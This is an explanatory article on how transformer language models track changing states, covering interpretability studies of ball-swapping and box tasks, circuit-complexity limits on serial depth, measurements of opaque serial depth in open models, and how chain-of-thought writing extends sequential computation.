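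Both types of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training lists and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the order did, so on a list somewhat beyond the limit, their answer would be one of the 60 orders with the correct parity, but often the wrong one. In one experiment with three objects, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer lists. Once the training lists had reached 25 items, all five models were perfect at that length, but only the two that went on to develop the associative algorithm could already handle 50.

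The parity heuristic seems to help early in training but hinder learning later. Models that use it learn the parity for all 100 items before they learn the exact orders, and the remaining calculation needed to find the exact order appears hard to learn reliably. Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, since the order of the training examples can decide it, and partly on earlier training. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from random weights tended to learn the parity-associative one. Training a model to predict parity beforehand made it adopt the parity-associative algorithm.

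### Boxes described in sentences

Those models had special training on an artificial language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ordinary sentences, using a task adapted from Kim and Schuster (2023). A text says what is in each of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the contents. The models were Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B.

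A model that kept track of all seven boxes should have a record of their contents when it reaches the question. Two kinds of probe tested for this record in the activations at the final "the". A global probe predicted which box each object was in, if any, and a local probe predicted whether each object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probe's accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 by chance. The local probe reached about 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance.

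The 0.9 overstates how good the local record is, because most of the objects mentioned are in other boxes and "no" is usually the right answer. The probe found 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of those it placed there were right. Probes did much worse earlier in the text. At the box number in each sentence about a change, they found only 29 per cent of the objects in that box at that point, and only 13 per cent of those they placed there were right. So the model seems to gather a box's contents when asked about them, instead of updating them after each change.

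The model could still replay the relevant changes at that point, one layer after another. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues instead found traces of both in about the same layers of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, which suggests that these models combine the relevant sentences in parallel.

These negative results have limits. A linear probe can miss a record that is there, as the first linear probes did with Othello-GPT's board. CodeLlama was also poor at the task, giving the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 2 to 29 per cent of the time, depending on the number of changes. Llama 3.1 did better. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 91 per cent of the time after one change and 57 per cent after seven. But the researchers trained the probes on prompts without worked examples, so the probe results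 may not describe Llama 3.1 at its best.

### Binding and looking back

To gather the contents of Box 1, the model has to link each object in the text to its box. Researchers call this link **binding**. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 3 70B uses binding in short stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what one of the characters believes a container holds.

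The model assigns the characters, containers and drinks **ordering IDs**, internal markers that show whether each came first or second. It then retrieves the answer through a mechanism called a **lookback**. The model copies a marker to two positions in the text. One copy, the address, is placed alongside information that may be needed later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is placed where the model has to answer. The pointer forms an attention query that matches a key formed from the address, and attention then copies the payload to the answer position.

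The model answers a question about Carla's drink in two lookbacks. It first uses the markers for Carla and her container to find the marker for the second drink, then uses that marker to find the word "coffee". To check this, the researchers took the activations at the final position of another story, where the answer was tea, the first drink, and inserted them into the original story, where the answer was coffee. When they did this in a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations must therefore have carried the instruction to fetch the first drink, not a particular word. Inserting them after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then they already contained the fetched word.

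Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they process a story without access to what comes next. Working out the answer to every possible question would be wasteful. Putting addresses next to useful information takes little computation, and the model can select which ones to follow once it reaches the question.

Markers for position work less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 pairs or triples. Position determined what the model retrieved near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many mistakes fell on neighboring entries. The models also used the words themselves, so for "What does Ann love?" they could look for the group containing "Ann". This doesn't work for "Who loves pie?",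 because "Ann" comes before "pie" and attention can't carry information backward. The models instead used a pointer directly to "Ann". A formula combining position with these two methods matched the models' next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

### Putting, swapping and removing

Lookback was originally found in texts where nothing changes after the first description. Tang and colleagues discovered that CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" in much the same way. Four groups of attention heads pass on the position of the watch:

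1. In early layers, heads at the box number in the "put" sentence collect the position of the watch.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention of the same box and copy that position.
3. Heads at the last word of the question fetch the position from the question's box number.
4. In later layers, heads at the last word attend to the watch and raise its score as the next word.

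The same kind of circuit retrieves the peach that was in Box 1 from the start. The circuits for the two objects overlap considerably in the heads of their last two steps but use mostly different heads in the first two. Both carry the position in the same form. The "put" sentence therefore seems to add a second binding to the text rather than change a stored entry from "peach" to "peach and watch", so the model has to find both bindings.

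This fits the mistakes CodeLlama makes. When a text contained a single "put", the first word of the model's answer was right 91 per cent of the time, but the full answer only 19 per cent. It usually gave either the objects from the description or the one from the "put" sentence, and rarely both. An updated record of the box would have contained both.

Swapping is closer to the balls. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four Gemma and Llama models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in Boxes R and S. If the model updated its record of the boxes, R would now go with the sock. Alternatively, it could leave the record as it was and, when asked about R, look up what S originally contained. In symbols, if the swap exchanges boxes i and j, the model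 would change the address it looks up:

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

The experiments support the second method. Patching the activations at the full stop after the swap mainly affected answers about one box, while patching just before the answer had a larger effect for all three boxes. Oh and Demberg also changed the address in Gemma-2-9B directly by shifting the attention queries of a few heads towards the marker for another box. This changed which marker received the most attention in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a random shift of the same size. When they shifted the keys to match, the effect almost disappeared, as expected if the heads compare pointers with addresses. The Llama models relied more on the keys alone.

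In the ball example, this method would answer a question about place 1 after "swap 1 and 3" by looking up what place 3 held at the start. That is the last-swap heuristic, which fails on the four swaps. To answer correctly, the model would have to redirect its pointer several times, going backwards through the list, with each redirection depending on the one before. To find the ball in place 4 at the end, it would go from place 4 to place 3, then to place 2, which held B at the start. Oh and Demberg tested only single swaps, apart from some texts with an additional swap as a distraction, so it's still unclear whether these models can follow such a chain in one pass.

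Removing an object is a different problem, because the original binding is still in the text and the model has to ignore it. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks the removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name it. Probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" sentence. When the researchers erased the tag at the name, the model named the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag therefore means roughly that the object is gone, not that it has left a particular box.

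In the original box task this makes no difference, because each object occurs only once. It can cause a mistake when two boxes hold objects with the same name. Suppose Box 0 holds a pill, Box 3 holds a jar and another pill, and the pill in Box 0 is then removed. Box 3 still holds both objects, but the tag can make the model leave out the pill. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which they expected the tag to cause mistakes, then erased the tag in one layer to see whether the model would include the missing object again.

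| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B / Llama 3.1 70B | Failures repaired by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes hold an object with the same name, and the text removes one | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it into another box | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

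The first situation is the fairest test. In the second, a reader might also conclude that the writer had named the wrong box and meant the object to be gone. The high repair rates in both are good evidence that the tag causes most of these failures. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama much less in the third situation, where the model also has to recognise that the "put" came after the "remove". Llama 3.1 almost never failed there, so its 50 per cent repair rate is based on only a few texts. Its lower failure rates also show that larger models have more than a global tag, and Tang and colleagues found weak signs of a second mechanism that takes the box into account.

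### Why the models differ

Both studies found that transformers don't replay changes one by one. The models in the first study combined the changes into larger ones, layer by layer, while those in the second seemed to gather separate pieces of text. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the objects in their task are named. "Put the watch into Box 1" contains both the box and the answer, so a model can retrieve the watch without knowing what happened before. In the first study, an instruction like "Swap 1 and 3" doesn't say which balls move, and the final order doesn't appear in the text.

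The balls would be just as easy to retrieve if the list said "put C in place 1 and A in place 3" instead of "swap 1 and 3", because the last ball named for each place would be the answer for that place. The boxes would become harder if the text said "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2, then the contents of Box 2 to Box 3". No sentence would then connect the peach with Box 3, so the model would have to combine the two moves.

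The names can't be the whole explanation. Oh and Demberg's instruction to swap the items in two boxes doesn't name the items either, and their models still didn't update the whole record. A single swap may be too easy to require it. The training was also very different. Li and colleagues trained their models on a million lists and asked for the complete order after every item, so the question was always predictable. A general-purpose model reading about seven boxes can't predict which of them it will be asked about, if any. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in natural language. Training one model on both tasks would show whether it still works out what is in the boxes only after the question is asked.

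### More than a table, less than a replay

For five balls, the associative algorithm needs a rule for combining any two reorderings, which would fit in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. It can use that rule for every list its layers can cover, without storing answers to whole lists. It's also exact, unlike a bag of heuristics. But it isn't a simulation, because it doesn't use the order after three swaps to work out the order after four.

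Changing an intermediate order inside the network could therefore give a misleading result. Suppose a researcher changes CABDE to ACBDE at the position of the second swap, after the first layer of the ideal version of the algorithm. The final order becomes ECDBA, as it would in a simulation. But changing EABDC at the position of the third swap does not affect the final order, because the fourth position takes its input from the second. Li and colleagues saw signs of this structure when they erased the activations at one position at a time. Every position mattered in early layers, but the positions that mattered in later layers were increasingly far apart.

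Lookback is also general in that it can connect a name with a box even if the two have never appeared together before, because the network creates the addresses from the text it is given. When the text only describes objects being put into boxes, gathering the right sentences gives the same answer as simulating the events, whatever their order. When the text also describes objects being removed, the order matters. For example, "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 1" leaves a peach in the box, but reversing the two sentences leaves no peach there.

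## How many dependent steps fit into one pass

A network tracking five balls through a series of swaps can do some of the work in parallel, but it can't combine swaps 1 to 4 with swaps 5 to 8 until it has computed the overall effect of each group. The **serial depth** of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. The number of layers limits the serial depth of a single forward pass.

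A model that updates a state one event at a time needs a higher layer for each update, as with Othello-GPT's board. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the state as moving up through the network until no layers are left. Widening the layers lets the network compute more in parallel but doesn't increase the number of updates it can make in sequence.

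As with two-hop questions, a model can also reach a result too late to use it, even well before the last layer. In a story from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B interprets "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers, so the shallow layers that process later words can't use that interpretation. In a similar conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first advised Fred on footwear for a river bank, then said that the bank very likely had a cash machine. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

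### What a shallow circuit can compute

Computer scientists study serial depth using circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so a method that works for every length n is a family of circuits, one for each length. Two classes of problems matter here, and both limit circuit size to growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n².

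- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every n. Their gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs. Doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels.

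Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can replace a majority gate.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. That is enough bits to record any position in the text, but not enough to store a long text in one vector. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per value, so for long texts the proof allows more precision than they have.

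*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. Attention averages up to n values, which a circuit with majority gates can do at a fixed depth. The feed-forward part treats each position separately. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute one layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed. If each value has only a constant number of bits, the transformer falls into a weaker class that lacks majority gates.

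Transformers process all positions in parallel, which makes them practical to train on huge amounts of text but also makes their computation shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Why five balls are hard

Barrington's theorem shows that any problem in NC1 can be converted into a sequence of reorderings of five objects, so tracking five balls as they are reordered is as hard as any problem in NC1. The main trick in the conversion is to build a logical "and" out of reorderings.

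Let X and Y be statements. Move P sends the ball in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Move Q does the same for places 3, 4 and 5. The list of moves is to do P if X is true, do Q if Y is true, undo P if X is true, and then undo Q if Y is true.

| Move | Order if X and Y are true | Order if only X is true |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE | ABCDE |
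| P | CABDE | CABDE |
| Q | CAEBD | CABDE |
| undo P | AECBD | ABCDE |
| undo Q | AEBDC | ABCDE |

If both statements are true, the four moves together rotate the balls in places 2, 3 and 5, and the final order is AEBDC. Otherwise, every move that happens is later undone and the balls return to ABCDE. Because the combined effect is another rotation of three balls, the four moves can take the place of P or Q in a larger expression, with the places renumbered as needed. "Not" needs one extra move, and "or" follows from "and" and "not". Each level of nesting makes the list about four times longer, so an expression with log₂ n levels needs about n² moves. A rotation of three balls is the same as two swaps, so the list can also be written as swaps.

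This needs at least five balls to work at every level. With three or four, the moves always cancel out after a few levels of nesting. Mathematicians call such systems **solvable**, and their solvability is why a fully parallel method exists for three balls.

### What the limit rests on

If a transformer of fixed depth could track five balls through lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers think they are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to look for counterevidence. If a transformer learned a problem conjectured to lie outside TC0 and then solved much harder cases perfectly, this would hint that the conjecture is wrong.

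Even if the conjecture is true, the limit is asymptotic, so it applies as lists grow without end. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that it doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. For five balls, that length could be enormous. Applying 1,024 swaps one at a time takes 1,024 steps. The associative algorithm, which combines neighbors in pairs, leaves 512 reorderings after one round, 256 after two and one after ten. It does almost the same total work, 1,023 combinations, but those in each round happen at the same time. If each layer could do one round, a model with 26 layers could cover 2^26 swaps, or about 67 million.

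Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient for problems in which a machine with finitely many states reads up to n symbols. They note that the proof shows that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it, and finding it seems to be the greater obstacle in practice. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on programs in which five variables start with the values 0 to 4 and later lines move these values around. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect for a network that carries a state from token to token and updates it along the way.

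Combining events in pairs also takes a lot of capacity when a situation has many possible states, because the network has to represent what a stretch of events would do from every possible starting state. For the balls, a list of five places is enough. But a program with 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million states, and describing an arbitrary change could take an entry for each of them.

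For other problems, nobody knows a way to combine the steps like this. Merrill and Sabharwal list several, including planning and solving systems of linear equations, that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve exactly on large inputs if standard conjectures hold.

### Shortcuts that stop at the training length

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies when a shallow network can replace step-by-step simulation. It defines a **shortcut** as a way to compute every state of an automaton over T events with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. A shortcut always exists, because repeatedly combining events in pairs takes a number of layers proportional to log T.

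Solvable automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on T. This follows from the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, by which automata can be broken into simpler parts, roughly as whole numbers can be factorised into primes. The parts of a solvable automaton are counters that wrap around and memory cells that events can reset, with each part feeding the next. The parallel method for three balls, which counts flips and rotations, is an example. Attention suits both kinds of parts because it can count by averaging over many positions or find the last reset by focusing on one.

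A shortcut can be as short as one layer, which is enough to compute whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Two layers can track someone who walks along a corridor and stays put when an instruction would take them into the wall at either end. Whatever happened before the walker last touched a wall no longer matters, so the network only needs to find that moment and count the steps since then.

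Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learn accurate shortcuts for a wide variety of automata through ordinary training, but these shortcuts worked poorly on sequences whose lengths weren't in the training data.

The even-or-odd shortcut shows how this can happen. Attention counts the swaps, and the feed-forward part converts the count into "even" or "odd". The correct output alternates with each additional swap. A network trained on lists of up to 100 swaps can learn the right output for each count from 0 to 100, but nothing in its training determines the output for 101. In several of Liu and colleagues' constructions, the feed-forward part has to become wider as T grows.

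The pairwise method runs out of layers instead. Seven rounds cover 128 swaps, and a list of 129 needs an eighth. A transformer's layers don't share parameters, so an eighth layer, if there is one, doesn't automatically apply the rule that the first seven have learned. A step-by-step simulation, by contrast, uses the same transition rule at step 129 as at step 1. The pairwise method's limit fits the abrupt failures of the trained models in the previous section.

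### Trading depth for size

Liu and colleagues point out that a network of constant depth could store the result of every possible sequence of events, but it would have to be exceptionally wide. A network could instead store the results of shorter stretches and work through them in order. The table compares these options for 100 swaps of five balls, with ten possible swaps at each step.

| Method | Steps that must follow one another | Entries in the table it uses |
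|---|---|---|
| Look up the whole list | 1 | 10^100 |
| Look up ten swaps at a time | 10 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Apply one swap at a time | 100 | 1,200 |
| Combine reorderings in pairs | 7 | 14,400 |

The first three methods show the tradeoff between size and depth. A lookup replaces a simulation by storing the results of steps the network would otherwise carry out. The table grows exponentially with the number of steps it replaces, so in practice it can replace only short sequences. The pairwise method largely avoids this tradeoff by using the fact that, in the world being tracked, two reorderings in a row always amount to a single reordering.

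This is also why TC0 and NC1 limit the size of their circuits. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could solve any problem with a giant lookup table, and depth would not measure how much serial work a problem needs.

### Counting operations in a real model

The asymptotic results don't say how deep any existing model is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. Researchers can read the text that a model writes much more easily than its activations. **Opaque serial depth** measures the longest computation that a model can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token. In a standard transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass. For the function f that the network computes, they define depth as

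Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path through C)

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's parameter count, which excludes giant lookup tables. Each gate performs one elementary operation, which either combines two numbers (for example, by adding or multiplying them) or applies a function to a single number.

A small network illustrates the count. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

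- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies this function, which gives a depth of 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), which gives 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the results in pairs (2), which gives 3.

The total depth is 9. Adding four numbers takes two rounds for the same reason that combining four swaps does.

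The same method gives these figures for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

These figures are upper bounds because shallower circuits may exist. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured a circuit made by splitting the network's own calculations into elementary operations. Their automatic calculator misses some ways of saving steps, so it gives 5,728 for the smallest model instead of 4,490.

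The figures also don't measure steps of reasoning, because each step takes many elementary operations. Of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B, 22 let each position attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these adds 169 operations to the depth. Attention accounts for 71 of them and the feed-forward part for 28. Another 68 come from four normalisations, which rescale vectors to keep their values in a suitable range, and the last two add results to the residual stream. Using the result of one swap to work out the next takes attention, a feed-forward calculation or both, so the number of layers is a better rough guide than 4,490 to how many dependent steps fit into a pass. The model may still use fewer steps than would fit.

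Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used their calculator to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. The mixture model had 91 billion parameters in total, with about 11 billion active for each token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are likely to be shallower. But the mixture model also had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and a much shorter text length, so the mixture-of-experts design can't explain the whole difference.

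### Depth and the number of layers

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts depth under different rules. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10^26 gates. The paper also defines readable output more precisely. Text counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if later changes to the model haven't turned it into a code for something else. The paper's upper bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure, mainly because each gate can do more. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they follow the same rules.

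With one set of rules, depth correlates strongly with the number of layers across open-weight models, whose parameters are public. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual-stream vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the vector adds only four operations per layer.

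DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 have a greater measured depth than their layer counts suggest. DeepSeek's extra depth comes from a normalisation that the model repeats many times on just 16 numbers. This happens twice in each of 61 layers and adds about 100 operations each time, or about 12,200 in total. The normalisation uses no learned parameters, so it can hardly carry out any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard DeepSeek's high figure as a flaw in their measure. They take Kimi-K3's extra depth more seriously because it comes from layers that update a running state along the text.

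Among open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. They found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

Less is known about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the computation graphs in its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have increased serial computation mainly by having models write out more reasoning, since each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

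## How written steps let a model carry a process forward

A language model can carry out more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows by writing before it answers. It works out the effect of one event and writes the result as tokens, which enter at the first layer on the next pass. The text now holds the state, and the model can repeat this until it reaches the last event. Researchers call such text a **chain of thought** or, in earlier work, a **scratchpad**.

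### One swap per line

For the four swaps of the five balls, starting from ABCDE, the model could write these lines:

| Line | Letters copied from the same place in the line above | Letters copied from the other place in the swap |
|---|---|---|
| swap 1 and 3: CBADE | B, D, E | C, A |
| swap 2 and 3: CABDE | C, D, E | A, B |
| swap 1 and 5: EABDC | A, B, D | E, C |
| swap 3 and 4: EADBC | E, A, C | D, B |

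The model writes each letter in one small operation, copying a letter from the line above. If the current swap includes the place being filled, the model copies from the swap's other place. Otherwise, it copies from the same place. The fourth line takes no more dependent steps than the first, although the model has more text to search.

This applies the last-swap heuristic to one swap at a time, and for a single swap the heuristic is always right about the two places involved. The Gemma and Llama models that Oh and Demberg studied could already look up the contents of the other box after one swap, so they could do most of what this loop requires.

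The four lines contain 20 letters. If each letter is one token, a model with 26 layers can send a result through as many as 20 × 26 = 520 layers in sequence. Later passes can also use activations from earlier positions, but those activations feed only into higher layers, while the written token goes back to the first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

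### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* (2021). They noted that large models could write short programs but often couldn't predict what a program would do, and attributed this at least partly to the models having to answer in one forward pass. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters to trace each program by writing out every line as it runs, followed by the values of the variables. One of their programs doubles a variable twice, and its trace shows the value going from 8 to 16 to 32. On 200 short artificial programs, the model was right 41.5 per cent of the time with a trace and 20 per cent without one.

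Nye and colleagues also expected writing out steps to stop small errors from growing. A vector that represents the number 16 can be slightly off, and later layers can increase the error. But the model has to write either "16" or something else, and if it writes "16", the next step starts from an exact value.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large enough model doesn't need special training to benefit from written steps. With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had special training and a separate model to check its answers.

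In both cases, people supplied the form of the steps. Nye and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to let the model work out what to write. The model would be rewarded for correct answers, with a larger reward for shorter scratchpads. AI companies have used reinforcement learning this way on a large scale since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, though not necessarily with a reward for brevity. Frontier models now normally handle difficult questions by writing out long reasoning.

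The cleanest comparisons on state tracking use small transformers. They show what written steps make possible, but not how well a frontier model would do. Li and colleagues (2024) trained such models to combine a list of reorderings of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. When the models wrote out the intermediate orders, even those with few layers could do the task well.

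Part of this gain might come from the extra information in the training data, since a model can also learn from the intermediate orders how to solve the problem. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same orders at the input positions, without writing them down and reading them back. These models did much worse. In a similar test on addition, Nye and colleagues trained models with a scratchpad and then trained them to answer directly. The scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. The models therefore seem to need the written steps when they answer.

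### What each number of steps adds

Early theory concerned particular problems. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks by writing out derivations in ordinary notation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then asked what a transformer of fixed depth can do in general when the number of written steps grows with the input length n.

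| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, which probably exclude tracking five balls through lists of any length |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Run any finite automaton, including the five balls |
| About n² | Also find out whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

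The second row may be surprising, since even ten written steps give a model ten more passes through its layers. Li and colleagues (2024) explain why this doesn't help much as inputs grow. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens, each either "yes" or "no". It could write only 2^10 = 1,024 different texts. A circuit can have a separate branch for each text, check in every branch whether the model would have written those tokens, and take the answer from the one branch that passes. The branches work in parallel, so the circuit stays shallow, and their number grows only as a power of n. A text of n such tokens would need 2^n branches, far more than TC0 allows.

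Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for about n steps uses the same loop as the ball example. The last token the model wrote is the current state. At each step, an attention head fetches the next event from the input, a feed-forward layer finds the next state, and the model writes it. A list of n events takes n steps, plus one for a yes-or-no answer.

Finding the next event is harder than it sounds. After writing two states, the model needs event 3, so it has to count. Attention can count by averaging, but an average gives a fraction that shrinks as the text gets longer, so the same count looks different at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by turning each number v into a vector of length 1:

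φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2)

Multiplying v and 1 by the same positive factor doesn't change the result, so φ(3) is the same wherever the model computes it. The product φ(q) · φ(k) is 1 when q = k and less than 1 otherwise, so a query for event 3 matches event 3 best.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the text's length, including the written steps. It also assumes that attention gives equal weight to the best matches and none to anything else, and that the network can select part of a vector before normalising it, which is slightly more general than the usual design. The proof for more powerful machines also requires that a position can't attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits, such as the one that keeps a model with n steps within roughly n² time, don't need these assumptions about attention and normalisation.

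The numerical assumptions matter because neighboring numbers have very similar vectors. The product φ(3) · φ(4) is about 0.997, and φ(100) · φ(101) falls short of 1 by about five billionths, which is too little for an ordinary 32-bit number to record. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that rounding can break such constructions even on fairly short texts. Their own construction stores positions as binary digits and uses standard softmax attention, but its depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is then precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

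### A computer with text for memory

A **Turing machine** is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a state, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed rule uses the state and the symbol under the head to determine the next state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

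The token can't contain the whole tape, so it records only what has changed: the new state, the written symbol and the movement of the head. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the model then works out which symbol is under the head in three steps:

1. It adds up all the earlier movements to find the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step.

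If the head has never been there, the model uses the original input or treats the cell as blank.

The model can track the balls the same way. After "swap 1 and 3", it could write only "C in place 1, A in place 3" instead of the full order, and later look for the latest entry for each place. This saves little writing with five balls, but with 1,000 balls each line would need two entries instead of 1,000. The shorter format makes the model search further back, because the latest entry for a place may be hundreds of lines above.

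Simulating a machine that runs for a polynomial number of steps therefore takes only a polynomial number of tokens, which gives the last row of the table. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 with a different construction. They number the gates of a circuit so that each gate comes after its inputs, and the transformer writes the output of one gate per token. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward layer computes the result. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep it is. But the circuit's wiring is built into the vectors that mark positions in the text, so each input length can have its own program, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same parameters for every length.

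### The cost of an ordinary algorithm

A Turing machine's step count is a poor estimate of how many tokens a practical algorithm would take, because the machine's head has to move cell by cell to reach stored data, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any numbered memory cell. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on an ordinary computer, but can take about n² log n steps on a Turing machine simulating that computer. In general, if a transformer simulates a Turing machine that simulates an ordinary program, t steps of the program can take about t² tokens.

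*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) removes the intermediate machine. Whenever the program changes its memory, the model writes a new entry with an address and a value. To read an address, the model uses attention to find the latest entry for it. This is the same method as the record of ball changes, but it works for any program.

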